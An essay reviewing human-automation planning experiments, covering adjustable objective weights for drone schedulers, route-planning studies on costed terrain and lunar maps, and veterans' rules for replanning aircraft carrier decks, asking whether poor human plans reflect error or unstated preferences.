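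A study by Bruni and Cummings, which Clare describes, gives some reason to think that people can set priorities without doing much harm. Participants matched Tomahawk missiles from different launchers to planned missions. In one version, they chose and ranked the criteria that determined the weights, then adjusted the computer's solution by hand. Their performance was not statistically different from that of people using a more manual method, and they needed significantly fewer steps. But the study did not compare adjustable weights with fixed ones, as Forest and colleagues did, so ranking criteria could still be worse than leaving a well-chosen objective alone.

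At least some participants probably weighed risk or distance. They had permission to do so, the controls encouraged it, and they said they had. It is much less clear that this caused the whole difference in scores. The slider settings would help, because they record what each participant asked for before anyone requested an explanation. Better still, the researchers could have shown participants unlabeled plans from both versions and asked which they would fly. They could also have repeated the task with the instruction that only value and time mattered. If the gap in scores had then closed, preference would have been the likely cause. If not, the sliders would have been the leading explanation. Clare and colleagues noted the small sample and later ran a 30-person experiment of their own, in which operators changed the objective during a mission.

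### What sliders cannot express

Adjustable weights do not overcome nonlinear judgements or missing information, the two obstacles that Howe, Whitley and colleagues (2000) identified in *Mixed Initiative Scheduling for the Air Force Satellite Control Network*. No single weight can represent the preference of someone who doesn't mind risk below 5% but refuses anything above 10%, and users cannot adjust a weight for a factor that the designers left out of the formula.

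Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues (2004), in *Trading Places*, took a more modest approach to the same satellite network, which served more than 100 satellites through 16 antennas. Users typically submitted over 500 requests for a day's antenna time, and about 120 often remained in conflict after human schedulers had fitted in what they could. The schedulers could not just refuse these requests, because satellites are expensive and some of the work may be critical to defence. They therefore arbitrated at length, balancing many criteria that Barbulescu and colleagues call hard to quantify.

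The researchers left those criteria uncoded and had their algorithm minimise only the number of conflicts left before arbitration. The schedulers supported this goal. They regarded no conflict as worse than any other, and fewer conflicts meant less work and less negotiation with other agencies. On the busiest of the 12 real days tested, which had 483 requests, the best method still left at least 42 conflicts for people to resolve.

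Even an objective this simple can affect the decisions it leaves to people. Suppose one long request overlaps two short ones that could both use the same antenna. The algorithm leaves out the long request because that creates one conflict instead of two. If this happened often, long requests would usually be the ones that had to go to arbitration, although nobody had decided that they mattered less. The schedulers could correct this, but only if they noticed the pattern.

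In *Developing Mixed-Initiative Interaction with Intelligent Systems*, Hanson, Roth and colleagues (2004) studied people working with an algorithm that scheduled several drones. The operators thought more about overall goals and tactical objectives than about optimising numbers, and they wanted to understand why the algorithm made its recommendations. Hanson's team argued that letting operators communicate such goals to the algorithm would increase trust and produce plans closer to what the operators wanted.

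Suppose an operator wants to destroy a radar site before the other drones come within its range. None of the five weights in Forest's experiment describes the order of events at a single site. Raising the weight on mission time would hurry the entire mission and might drop a valuable target elsewhere, and it might not move the radar strike forward. The resulting plan would look as if the operator had set the weights badly, even though the operator knew exactly what to ask for and had no control that could express it. Forest's participants found the sliders intuitive, but intuitive sliders may still be unable to produce the plan an operator wants.

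Operators' complaints often mix this problem with a lack of understanding of the planner. In another drone experiment that Clare describes, the automated planner frustrated about 35% of the participants. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Others reported that they did not always understand what it was doing. A person who cannot see why a planner chose something may conclude that it has the wrong priorities when it is staying within a limit, such as fuel, that the display does not show. Explaining the choice might help that person, but changing the planner's weights would not.

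Miller and colleagues tried to let operators work in tactical terms with a system called Playbook. They identified common drone tasks, grouped them into "plays", and gave operators a template for each. An operator could call for a familiar manoeuvre without converting it into weights. The system worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues think it may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because operators can choose only from plays prepared in advance.

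## Routes over costed terrain and on the Moon: error or preference?

Before inferring a preference from a low-scoring plan, it helps to know how much errors lower people's scores when they care only about scoring well. The experiment with six drone planners could not measure this. Some route-planning experiments come closer, because the participants had little reason to want anything except a route that scored well.

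### Tracing routes for money

Zhang, Maddula and Maloney (2010), in *Planning routes across economic terrains*, had 12 people trace routes with a finger on a large touch screen. Each centimetre cost one point in field, three in yellow desert and five in red desert. The start and destination were 24 cm apart, and the straight line between them crossed 12 cm of desert. But the desert tapered to a point on one side, so participants could save points by taking a detour and crossing where it was narrower. They earned the difference between the cost of the straight route and the cost of their own, at 200 points to the dollar.

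Suppose the desert is red and narrows to 6 cm across at a point 10 cm to the side of the straight route. The straight route costs 72 points, of which 60 are for desert. Crossing at the narrower point takes about 27 cm of field and 6 cm of desert, which costs 57 points, so the detour earns the participant 15 points. If the desert is yellow, the same detour earns only three. A wider detour would shorten the desert crossing further but lengthen the rest of the trip, so the cheapest route balances the two.

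Participants knew the terrain costs and had practised on each terrain, but over 300 trips only one of the 12 earned as much as the best routes would have earned, after a correction for unsteady fingers. The other 11 earned a median of 71% of the maximum. Their routes were closer to the best ones than this percentage suggests. In the example above, someone who earned 71% of the possible 15 points would have taken a route costing 61 points instead of 57, or about 8% more.

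The participants may have wanted something besides money, such as less effort. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Nine of the 12 traced routes that were longer on average than the cheapest ones, four of them by at least 20%, so they were not minimizing physical effort. Those who took longer to plan did not earn significantly more, although a moderate link would be easy to miss with only 12 people. Mental effort is harder to rule out, because the average trip paid less than ten cents and some people may have decided that a rough answer would do.

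Seven participants made a more obvious mistake. The top and bottom halves of the screen were mirror images, so the cheapest route was symmetrical, with a turn at each edge of the desert. These seven tended to turn at only one edge. Afterwards they explained that the shortest distance between two points is a straight line, but the charge depended on terrain as well as distance. Their reason was a mistaken belief about what would be cheap, so they would presumably have changed the route if someone had pointed out the mistake.

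### A curve that fits the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain the routes by supposing that costs felt larger or smaller to participants than the points they paid. Their model raises each cost to a power, α. If α is 1, costs count at face value. If α is 2, a cost of 30 points counts nine times as much as a cost of 10, and if α is ½, it counts only about 1.7 times as much. The best-fitting α was above 1 for seven participants and below 1 for five. The model explained more than 70% of the variation in routes for all but one participant, with a median of 85%.

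This looks like a finding about preferences, as if seven people especially disliked large costs. But the trips involved no gamble, and applying a rising curve to the total cost of each route leaves the cheapest route the cheapest. The curve can change the choice only if a person applies it to parts of the route and then adds up the results. The researchers tried two ways of doing this:

separate costs = (first field leg)ᵅ + (desert leg)ᵅ + (last field leg)ᵅ

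added costs = (whole route at the field price)ᵅ + (surcharge for the desert)ᵅ

Participants' earnings depended only on the total, so neither way of splitting it matches anything they stood to gain or lose. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the separate-costs version can even favour a route that is longer and has a larger share of desert. If α is ½ and the desert is yellow, a route with 10 cm of field, 4 cm of desert and another 10 cm of field scores √10 + √12 + √10, or about 9.8. A route with 19 cm of field, 5 cm of desert and another 1 cm of field scores about 9.2, so it seems cheaper, although it costs 35 points and the first route costs 32. Separate costs gave the best fit for six of the participants, who were adding up wrongly if they did plan this way.

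The curves also differ from those usually found in experiments with money lotteries, where most people's curves for losses are decelerating. Here a slight majority were accelerating. The values of α therefore probably describe how people judged terrain on a screen more than how they felt about losing points. *The principles of pedestrian route choice* (2022), a review, similarly objects that utility models in general assume people know the cost of every alternative and pick the best, when people may be following a rule of thumb. Someone who always crossed the desert halfway to its tip would still get a value of α. A planner that used these curves as its coded objective would reproduce the participants' losses.

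### Planning walks on the Moon

Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, studied a task with more factors. They gave 34 people, mostly graduate students, a map of lunar terrain and asked them to find the cheapest walking route for an astronaut as fast as they could. Participants placed points on the map, and the computer worked out the cost of the route. One group saw contour lines, another saw colours that marked the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from each place, and a third saw both. Everyone worked with the same four cost functions, from the simplest to the most complex:

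- distance = length of the route
- time = distance ÷ walking speed, which depends on the slope
- metabolic cost = rate of energy use × time
- exploration cost = metabolic cost × sun score

The sun score is lowest (best) when the sun is high and off to one side, because Apollo astronauts had found it hard to navigate on the grey surface without contrast. In two further trials, the computer's cost estimates were wrong. The researchers warned participants about this and showed them roughly how large the errors were.

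The time function was by far the hardest for participants, although the researchers had expected people to do worse as the functions became more complex. The choice of map made no overall difference. The table shows how far the participants' routes exceeded the lowest possible cost, on average. The metabolic figure comes from Márquez's thesis on the same experiment, *Human-Automation Collaboration* (2007).

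| Cost function | Accurate estimates | Faulty estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3% | not tested |
| Time | 26% | 22% |
| Metabolic | 7% | not tested |
| Exploration | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The thesis gives much higher figures for the time function, 60% with accurate estimates and 53% with faulty ones. The later article does not explain the difference, but the time function is the worst in both.

The formulas account for much of this result. Apollo astronauts typically walked at 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second, depending on the slope, so a metre of slow ground could take four times as long as a metre of fast ground. Energy per metre varies much less, because slow walking burns energy at a lower rate. Leaving aside the work of climbing, the experiment's formula makes that rate roughly proportional to 0.661v + 0.115, where v is the speed in metres per second. Dividing by v gives the energy per metre,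 which is only about 29% higher at the slowest speed than at the fastest.

Cummings and colleagues illustrate this with a single route. A small adjustment changed its cost by 26% under the time function, while a larger one changed it by only 2.6% under the exploration function. They suggest that the large changes in the displayed cost made the time function harder to optimise under time pressure.

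Poor planning may also have hurt scores less with the complex functions. Participants said they generally looked for the shortest route, which works well when cost roughly follows distance but badly when slope matters a lot. On average, they improved on their first route by 27% with the time function, where they scored worst, and by only 3% with the exploration function, which was the most complex. They finished close to the optimum on the exploration function largely because their first routes were already close to it. Each function also had its own start and goal, so one difficult stretch of terrain could explain part of the gap in scores.

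An analyst who treated excess cost as a sign of unstated factors would infer that the participants cared about something besides time in one trial, and about little except energy and sunlight in another. That inference would be badly wrong, because the same rule of thumb could have produced both results.

Participants may have weighed their own time against the quality of their routes. Márquez reports that they earned $10 an hour whatever routes they submitted. They were told of a penalty for slowness but not that it began at four minutes. Someone who quickly submitted a fair route may have struck the balance they wanted. By the thesis's figures, with the time function, the participant whose route came closest to the minimum cost (26% above it) spent five times as long as another whose route was 37% above it.

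The trials with faulty estimates produced clearer errors. Twelve of the 34 participants submitted an exploration route that was worse than their first attempt, by 3% on average, and six submitted a worse route with the time function, by 17%. When the estimates were accurate, only 2% of submissions were worse than the first attempt. People don't revise a route to make it worse, so these were mistakes, but the cause was bad information, not necessarily bad reasoning. Someone who saw only the two routes might have thought the participant's priorities had changed.

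Letting the computer do more of the planning reduces such errors, but people then know less about the situation. In another experiment in her thesis, Márquez compared a version in which participants built the route themselves with one in which the program generated most of it. The second version kept routes within a few percent of the lowest cost and saved about 1.3 minutes, but the share of participants who could answer at least three of four questions about the situation fell from 81% to 41%. People who know less about the situation are also less likely to notice that the formula has left something out.

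### An expert's hand-drawn traverses

*Multi-Objective Global Path Planning for Lunar Exploration With a Quadruped Robot* (Richter, Kolvenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares a planner's routes with traverses that a lunar geology expert had drawn by hand for a four-legged robot at two sites near the Moon's Aristarchus crater. The planner scored routes on energy use, crash risk and scientific interest. The researchers ran it with 1,000 combinations of weights on these criteria to see what routes were available, then picked the weights that worked best for each part of the traverse.

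At one site, the planner's route had almost the same length and energy use as the expert's, but its science score was 36.3% higher and its estimated crash risk was 45.6% lower (19.6% compared with 36.0%). On the coded factors alone, the expert's route was therefore not on the Pareto front. Some of the shortfall is probably error, because it is hard to judge by eye the combined effect of many small differences in slope and rockiness on the risk of a crash, and few scientists would nearly double the risk of losing a robot without a strong reason.

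The comparison cannot show whether the expert had such a reason, because it scores both routes only on the factors in the formula. The science score is the average interest of the map squares along the route. At this site, the researchers marked craters, pits and boulders by hand, then blurred the map to draw the planner towards them. A tenth boulder of the same kind counts as much as the first, and the order of visits makes no difference. An expert who wanted to see one of each kind, or to reach the most important boulder before anything went wrong, would not score higher for doing so. The formula also omits sunlight and radio contact, which Richter and colleagues mention as possible additions.

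The planner also used the expert's landing place, final position and approximate course, so both routes reflect whatever the expert valued in choosing that course. The comparison mainly tests how well the planner can work out the details of a course an expert has already chosen. It is much weaker evidence of whether the planner could have chosen the course itself.

At the other site, Herodotus Mons, the researchers made an exception to their rule that the planner's route must not use more energy than the expert's. The route they proposed used 5.2% more, but it zigzagged up a steep section where a direct climb would have been much riskier. Their reason is visible in the results because risk was one of the coded factors. If the expert had spent extra energy to keep the robot in sunlight, the results would have shown only the extra energy.

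### Separating error from preference

The touch-screen task could expose errors because the payoffs were known, but it gave people almost no other goals to pursue. The lunar traverses offered the expert many possible goals, but the comparison could not identify which ones mattered to the expert. To separate error from preference, an experiment would need known costs, repeated choices and a chance for people to reconsider after seeing the costs.

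Telling people what to minimise is not enough to show whether a poor route reflects error or preference. Linkenauger, Weser and Proffitt (2019), in *Choosing efficient actions*, asked people to pick the path up a hill that would use the least energy. On slopes of up to 14° the best path is straight up, and on steeper ones it is a zigzag that climbs at 14°. On a real 26° hill, 26 students chose paths that were 20° to 23° closer to the straight line than the best path, even though they had climbed a few metres of their chosen path and could change it until it felt right. They may have underestimated the effort of a steep climb, or they may have cared about saving time although the instructions mentioned only energy. Paying them according to the energy they saved would have made the second explanation less likely.

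In another experiment by Linkenauger and colleagues, 22 students chose between pairs of paths in virtual reality, walked on an increasingly steep treadmill for five minutes, and then made the choices again. The share of efficient choices rose from 53% to 75% on steep hills but fell from 77% to 57% on shallow ones. If the treadmill had only corrected their estimates, both figures should have risen. The students seem to have become warier of steepness in general, and they may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. People may judge effort better while walking. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, a 2025 review, describes evidence that people will walk further to save energy.

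Repeated choices are most useful when the costs vary. *Behavioural thermal regulation explains pedestrian path choices in hot urban environments* (2022) describes an experiment that offered pedestrians a shorter, sunnier route or a longer, shadier one. In its model, each metre in the sun counts as β metres in the shade, so someone who chooses 400 m of shade over 300 m of sun has a β of more than 1.33. Over many choices between routes of different lengths, a person with a settled preference should switch at about the same β, while someone who misjudges distances will be less consistent.

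Choices between options that are equal on some measure can also help show what people are optimising. *Human locomotion over obstacles reveals real-time prediction of energy expenditure* (2023) tested four quantities that people might be optimising when they either step across a hole or step down into it and back up. If they are minimising a particular quantity, they should have no bias when it is the same for both options, and should choose the option with less of it more often as the difference grows. Only the energy used over the whole crossing fitted this pattern. In the fitted model, people choose the lower-energy option about 88% of the time when it saves one joule per kilogram per metre. A bias between equal options would have suggested either an unstated factor or a habit.

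Habits are easy to mistake for preferences because both are consistent. *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments* (2015) discusses people's tendency to favour routes that start straight or head in a particular compass direction, which sometimes makes them choose a worse one. Rotating or flipping the map can reveal such a habit, since the costs stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the desert from left to right, ten of the 12 participants flipped their routes to match, but one right-handed participant still drifted about 2 cm to the left.

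These experiments mostly gave participants no chance to reconsider. The touch-screen participants saw only their total after every 50 trips, and the lunar participants saw the cost of their own routes but not of the lowest-cost one. The blind comparison that would have helped with the drone plans would also work here, if people saw each route's true cost. Anyone who switched to the lower-cost route had probably made a mistake the first time. If someone kept the higher-cost route, the experimenter could raise its cost until the person gave it up, which would show how much the unstated factor was worth to them.

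Richter and colleagues already had most of what they needed for such a test. They could have shown the expert both Aristarchus routes with their scores and asked which one the robot should take. If the expert still preferred the hand-drawn route, they could have asked what justified the extra 16 percentage points of crash risk, and perhaps added it to the planner's map.

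## Operators who change the objective during a mission

Asking an expert to explain a choice takes time, and an operator with several drones in the air may have only seconds. Clare and colleagues tested a quicker way to correct a planner, in which people changed its coded objective during a simulated mission by clicking on the factors that mattered most at that moment. Unlike the earlier test with six drone planners, which had fixed targets and no surprises, this study had 30 participants and changed their orders during some missions.

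### One operator and four vehicles

Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a boat and an armed aircraft. For 20 minutes they searched an area of land and water for ten moving targets, tracked those they found, and destroyed hostile ones when their orders allowed it. The participant identified every target and had to approve every weapon launch. Participants could also create tasks, such as searching one part of the map, but could not command individual vehicles.

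A planner proposed schedules. Whenever it found one that scored at least 5% better than the current schedule, a button flashed green and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two, try to add tasks that the planner had left out, and accept or reject the result. Once the operator accepted a schedule, the planner sent the vehicles a prioritised list of tasks. The vehicles divided these among themselves with the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which works like an auction with two repeating steps:

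1. Each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward and bids for them. Its bid for a task is the amount that the task would add to the score of its own plan.
2. The vehicles exchange this information with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder.

The vehicles repeat the steps until the assignment stops changing, and no two end up with the same task. Because no central computer assigns the tasks, the vehicles can continue if they lose contact with the ground.

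The method is fast, but it doesn't always find the best division of tasks. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that used the same test bed, Clare (2013) calls the algorithm "provably good, but suboptimal". Suppose the fixed-wing aircraft and the helicopter each have time for one task. Tracking a tank would add 10 points to the aircraft's plan and 8 to the helicopter's, while searching a valley would add 9 to the aircraft's and 2 to the helicopter's. The aircraft wins the tank and the helicopter gets the valley, for a total of 12 points. Swapping the tasks would give 17. An operator who objected to this assignment would be right even under the planner's existing weights.

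### Five factors and three interfaces

Ten participants used the test bed's original objective, which they could not change. It rewarded schedules for including many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and for reducing the time lost when vehicles switched between tasks. The other 20 could choose from five factors:

- *Area coverage* sent the vehicles to search as much new ground as possible. They ignored the operator's own search tasks and stopped actively tracking known targets.
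- *Search and loiter tasks* made them carry out the searches the operator had created, and made the armed aircraft circle wherever the operator chose.
- *Target tracking* rewarded schedules that tracked more of the known targets.
- *Hostile destruction* sent the armed aircraft to attack hostile targets that another vehicle was tracking.
- *Fuel efficiency* slowed the vehicles down so that they had to refuel less often.

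Ten of these participants had a single-priority interface, which let them select one factor at a time. The other ten had a combination interface, which let them select as many as they liked.

A selected factor had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05, so unselected factors still counted a little. The exception was hostile destruction, which had a weight of 0 when unselected because even a small positive weight might have led the planner to schedule an attack whenever the armed aircraft had no higher-value task. The researchers tuned the weights by trial until the vehicles' behaviour seemed intuitive. They avoided sliders because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

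Each participant flew two missions. In one, the orders were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones throughout. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes:

| Minute | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | Search as widely as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5 | Search the south-east and south-west, then track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
| 10 | Track all targets closely. Saving fuel comes second and destroying hostile targets third. |
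| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The orders at minute ten ranked three factors, but neither interface could express such a ranking. The combination interface could only weight tracking and fuel equally or weight one 20 times as much as the other. These invented schedules, each scored from 0 to 1 for tracking and for fuel efficiency, show why these limits matter.

| | Tracking | Fuel | Total with only tracking selected | Total with both selected | Total with fuel at half weight |
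|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.915** | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Schedule 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.905 | 1.38 | **1.13** |
| Schedule 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | **1.50** | 1.10 |

Schedule 2 fits the orders well because it saves a good deal of fuel and loses almost no tracking. But the planner would propose schedule 1 if the operator selected only tracking, and schedule 3 if the operator selected both tracking and fuel. It would propose schedule 2 only if fuel had a weight between 0.1 and 0.6. Clare and colleagues suggest that later versions could let operators rate each factor high, medium or low, or rank the factors.

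### Similar results and more confidence

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three interfaces. The table below shows the averages from Clare's 2010 thesis on the experiment. In each cell, the first figure is for the mission with constant orders and the second is for the mission with changing orders.

| | Fixed | Single-priority | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61%, 60% | 62%, 61% | 64%, 63% |
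| Targets found | 72%, 90% | 87%, 91% | 84%, 89% |
| Time targets were tracked | 90%, 88% | 85%, 85% | 91%, 89% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40%, 47% | 63%, 77% | 65%, 90% |
| Confidence in own plans (1 to 5) | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.9, 2.8 | 3.7, 3.2 |

With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. Participants using the same interface typically differed by about ten percentage points in the area they covered, so a real advantage of five points would probably not have been statistically significant.

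The widest performance gap was in targets found under constant orders, where the fixed group trailed the others by at least 12 percentage points. Those orders didn't mention searching. The changing orders began with an instruction for everyone to search, and under them the fixed group caught up, although its members still couldn't change the objective. They could create search tasks, which affected what the vehicles did without changing the weights. This may be why adjustable weights made so little difference overall.

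All three groups found more targets under changing orders, and about two thirds of the improvement came from the fixed group. Clare suggests that the new orders may have helped by reminding people of their goals, or that one mission may have been easier despite the researchers' efforts to match the two.

The combination group did better on two measures of situational awareness, which is how well a person keeps track of what is happening. The first was relabelling unknown targets after intelligence reports revealed whether they were hostile or friendly. The second was answering two questions about the mission, sent by text message during each flight. The averages imply that the combination group answered 38 of 40 questions correctly, compared with 32 for the single-priority group and 30 for the fixed group. Choosing priorities may have made people pay closer attention to their goals and to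 what the vehicles would do next.

These differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis included about 36 statistical tests by Clare's count. If the interfaces and missions had no effect, 36 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result 84% of the time. Neither awareness result remains significant after Clare's correction for multiple tests.

The finding that the combination group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the fixed group did still holds. Under constant orders, for example, the combination group rated its performance 3.9 out of 5 on average, and the fixed group rated its own 2.8. But the combination group was not significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules, and its measured performance was not significantly better. As with the six drone planners, the fact that people liked having control is not evidence that it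 improved their plans.

### One priority at a time

The single-priority group did best at following the first set of changing orders, finding an average of 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 for the fixed group and 5.9 for the combination group. Clare and colleagues think that focusing the planner on a single goal helped it pursue that goal. But anyone in the combination group could have given the planner the same objective by selecting area coverage alone. If the explanation is right, the advantage came from an interface that stopped people from selecting several goals at once.

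Three findings cast doubt on the result. The single-priority group did not cover significantly more ground in those five minutes, though a better search should have found more targets by doing so. The difference in targets found is not significant after correction for multiple tests, and by the end of the mission the three groups had found almost the same number.

The restriction also made more work for participants. Those in the single-priority group changed the objective 28.3 times per mission on average, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for the combination group. They had to keep switching between tracking and destruction because the constant orders required both. Selecting tracking reduced the weight of destruction to zero, and selecting destruction reduced the weight of tracking to 0.05, even though the armed aircraft could attack only targets that another vehicle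 was tracking. Four of the ten complained in writing about being limited to one factor, and others had complained aloud during training.

All three people who broke the rules of engagement were in this group. They destroyed hostile targets during the first ten minutes of the mission with changing orders, when the orders forbade it. If the interface had no effect on these violations, the chance that all three would occur in the same group of ten is about 9%, so the pattern is suggestive but could be a coincidence. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, poor training or poor design, though they suspect that making so many changes left more room for error.

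Whatever the cause, the violations were almost certainly mistakes. The orders were explicit, and the participants had no evident reason to want an early attack. The planner scheduled attacks only if the operator had selected hostile destruction, and a person then had to approve the launch. For these three participants, both human controls failed. A person who has just told the planner to prioritise attacks may not be a very independent check on the attack it proposes.

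Clare's analysis of the participants' strategies leaves open whether frequent changes were harmful in general. People who made more changes in total tended to cover more ground, but people who made more changes each time they opened the scheduling screen tended to cover less. The single-priority group made more changes by both measures.

### Tricking the planner

The fixed group's objective still counted attacks while they were banned, so the planner kept proposing them. The test bed's designers had assumed that operators would always have permission to destroy hostile targets, and the approval window only let operators approve the attack or change the target's label from hostile to unknown. The researchers trained participants to change the label. All ten did so at least once in the mission with changing orders, and nine did so at least twice. Many then failed to change the label back when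 attacks became legal. Clare therefore left the fixed group out when comparing the number of hostile targets destroyed in that mission.

These participants knew what the target was, but they entered false information about it because the interface gave them no way to enter the real priority. Anyone who later read the log would conclude that the operators had become unsure about what they had seen, when they were actually following orders. Nearly four minutes into this mission, the fixed group also took an average of 22 seconds to answer a text message, compared with about nine in each of the other groups. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that adjustable objectives freed up mental capacity, but the fixed group may have been slower because it was busy cancelling attacks.

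Adjustable weights solved this problem. Participants who could change the objective turned attacks off by not selecting them, and they used the relabelling button only once in all their missions. This is a good reason to let operators change the weights when priorities among known factors change, as they do when new orders arrive.

Even with the combination interface, which gave the most control, one participant wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The participant added that it made some obviously poor decisions and seemed to hide a lot. A member of the single-priority group did not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle.

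Across all three groups, 53% of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves. They could not do this with the weights, which affected which tasks the planner chose but not which vehicle carried them out. Some of these participants may have noticed real flaws, like the poor division of tasks between the aircraft and the helicopter in the example above. Others may have missed a limit, such as a vehicle needing to refuel soon, so Clare recommends that the planner show why it could not assign a task.

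Three of the 20 people who could adjust the objectives also thought that the planner favoured some of their selected factors over others, although the weights were equal. Clare suspected a flaw in the planner, but equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. If the possible schedules range from 40% to 90% on tracking but only from 50% to 55% on fuel efficiency, tracking will determine nearly every choice.

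Adjustable weights still cannot express a factor missing from the list, and creating tasks only partly solves this. An operator who wanted to keep the boat near a harbour, in case a target appeared there, could create a search task at the harbour and prioritise search tasks. But the planner might send the helicopter instead, and it would count the task as complete once the harbour had been searched, even though the operator wanted the boat to stay.

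Clare notes that Márquez, after her experiments with lunar routes, recommended letting users change the variables in a cost function and the relationships between them. This goes further than changing weights, and it is harder to provide during a mission because the planner needs a way to calculate any new variable for every schedule it considers. An operator who becomes worried about losing the boat can't add that risk to the objective unless the planner has some information about where the danger is.

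### Better weights or better judgement

Clare and colleagues leave open whether participants had simply set the weights better than the designers, or whether their changes had taken the system beyond what it could have achieved on its own. If people had only found better weights, designers could copy those weights and do without the person, but not if the benefit depended on a person's judgement during the mission.

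The experiment was not set up to answer this question, because the fixed group's objective contained different factors from the other groups'. Any difference in results could have come from the factors rather than from the freedom to adjust them. A fourth group with the same five factors at fixed weights would have made the comparison fairer. A fifth group could have used a planner that selected factors automatically whenever new orders arrived. If that planner had done as well as the participants who adjusted the factors themselves, then those participants' main contribution would have been to pass on the orders.

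The task also mostly required participants to pass on orders. The researchers chose the five factors because these closely matched the measures they would use to judge participants, and they offered a $100 gift card for the best performance. Participants therefore had little reason to pursue anything else. The experiment shows a good deal about how people communicate priorities they have been given, but much less about whether they would use the same controls to express their own unstated preferences.

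Clare's master's thesis proposes simulating many missions to look for the best weights, but describes this as difficult. The best result is hard to define when priorities keep changing, and missions are so unpredictable that there may be no best fixed rule for setting the weights.

Later work on the test bed gives some evidence that operators can contribute more than weights for the objective. Clare's 2013 thesis cites another study by Cummings and colleagues, in which motivated operators improved on what a multi-vehicle scheduling system achieved without active human guidance. That study compared operators with an unguided planner, so a planner with better weights might have matched them.

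Clare also ran a new experiment in which some participants first read favourable comments about the planner from earlier users and others read unfavourable ones. People who often played computer games tended to trust the planner too much. Among these players, those who read the unfavourable comments performed 10% better than those who read the favourable ones. This result covers only one subgroup, but it fits Clare's expectation that people who trusted a suboptimal planner less would intervene more often and improve its results. If so, they were helping the planner search for better schedules under its existing objective rather than correcting the objective.

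### Flying outdoors

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, with no missed targets or false alarms. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, by Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), discusses both the experiment and outdoor flights that exposed this kind of system to vehicle failures and an uncertain environment. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes outdoor trials in which three quadcopters and a fixed-wing aircraft supported a simulated resupply scenario involving a cargo drone. The vehicles used the same bidding algorithm, and the operator again created and changed tasks without controlling individual vehicles.

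Thirteen of the 14 trials achieved their objectives. The researchers credit tools that monitored the vehicles' condition and helped the system cope with failures. They also saw "churning", in which the system kept revising its routes and division of tasks, and linked it to the uncertainty of operating outdoors. An auction can produce this behaviour when two bids are close. If one drone bids 5.1 for a task and another bids 5.0, the task may switch to the second drone when a gust of wind delays the first, then switch back after the next gust. An operator might mistake these reversals for a change in the planner's priorities, although the objective is the same and only the planner's estimates have changed.

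## Aircraft carrier decks: veterans' rules against an integer program

Frequent changes of plan would be especially unwelcome on an aircraft carrier, where people working among moving aircraft have to learn of each one. In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues tested nine rules of thumb that experienced US Navy personnel use to reschedule a flight deck, the first of which is to change as little as possible. In simulated emergencies, the rules did better than an automated planner on most measures and usually left more slack to absorb further problems. The Navy had never codified the rules, and several of them protect things that the planner's coded objective left out.

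### Replanning a flight deck

A Nimitz-class carrier has four catapults and one landing strip. Catapults 3 and 4 overlap the strip, so they can't launch aircraft while others are landing. Returning aircraft queue in a holding pattern called the Marshal stack, and the lowest one lands next. A pilot who misses the arresting wires has to take off again and rejoin the queue.

A broken catapult or a fuel leak can make the schedule unworkable, and officers known as deck handlers must then quickly make a new one. MIT News describes them moving metal cut-outs of aircraft around a table nicknamed the "Ouija board" and using coloured pins to mark the ones that need fuel or repairs. They have no standard training in replanning, and the Navy does not routinely measure how well they do it.

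Ryan's team asked more than two dozen people, including former naval aviators and instructors of deck crew, how they would respond to example emergencies. The answers were consistent enough to condense into nine rules. The researchers then applied the rules to a problem in front of the interviewees, who confirmed or corrected the resulting plan.

Three rules apply everywhere: change the schedule as little as possible, save time without jeopardising safety, and stop work if anyone is in immediate danger. On deck, handlers spread the work evenly to limit crew fatigue and equipment wear, keep as many catapults and other resources available as they can, and direct traffic towards the middle of the deck. The last three rules cover the landing order, where to park aircraft after landing, and faults in the air. A fault that endangers the pilot needs action at once, while a less serious one can wait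 if dealing with it now would disrupt the deck.

### The planner's objective

The automated planner was an integer linear program. In such a program the variables must be whole numbers, and the computer looks for values that make one weighted sum as small as possible while keeping others within limits. Here each variable answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular jet starts refuelling at a particular moment, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program minimised this total, added up over every task of every aircraft:

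total = sum of (aircraft's priority × time at which it completes the task)

Priorities ran from 1 to 5. Every aircraft started at 3 and moved up to 5 if it developed a leak. A minute's delay therefore carried a penalty of 5 points for a leaking aircraft and 3 for any other. If all the aircraft had the same tasks left, the program would delay the leaking one by an extra minute whenever that cut the others' total delay by more than 1 minute 40 seconds.

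Some limits were absolute:

- Each aircraft had to do its tasks once and in the right order.
- A catapult, refuelling station or landing strip could not serve more aircraft than it had room for.
- Tasks that would endanger each other, such as landing and launching from catapult 3, could not start together.
- A leaking aircraft had to start landing before its fuel or hydraulic fluid fell to a critical level.

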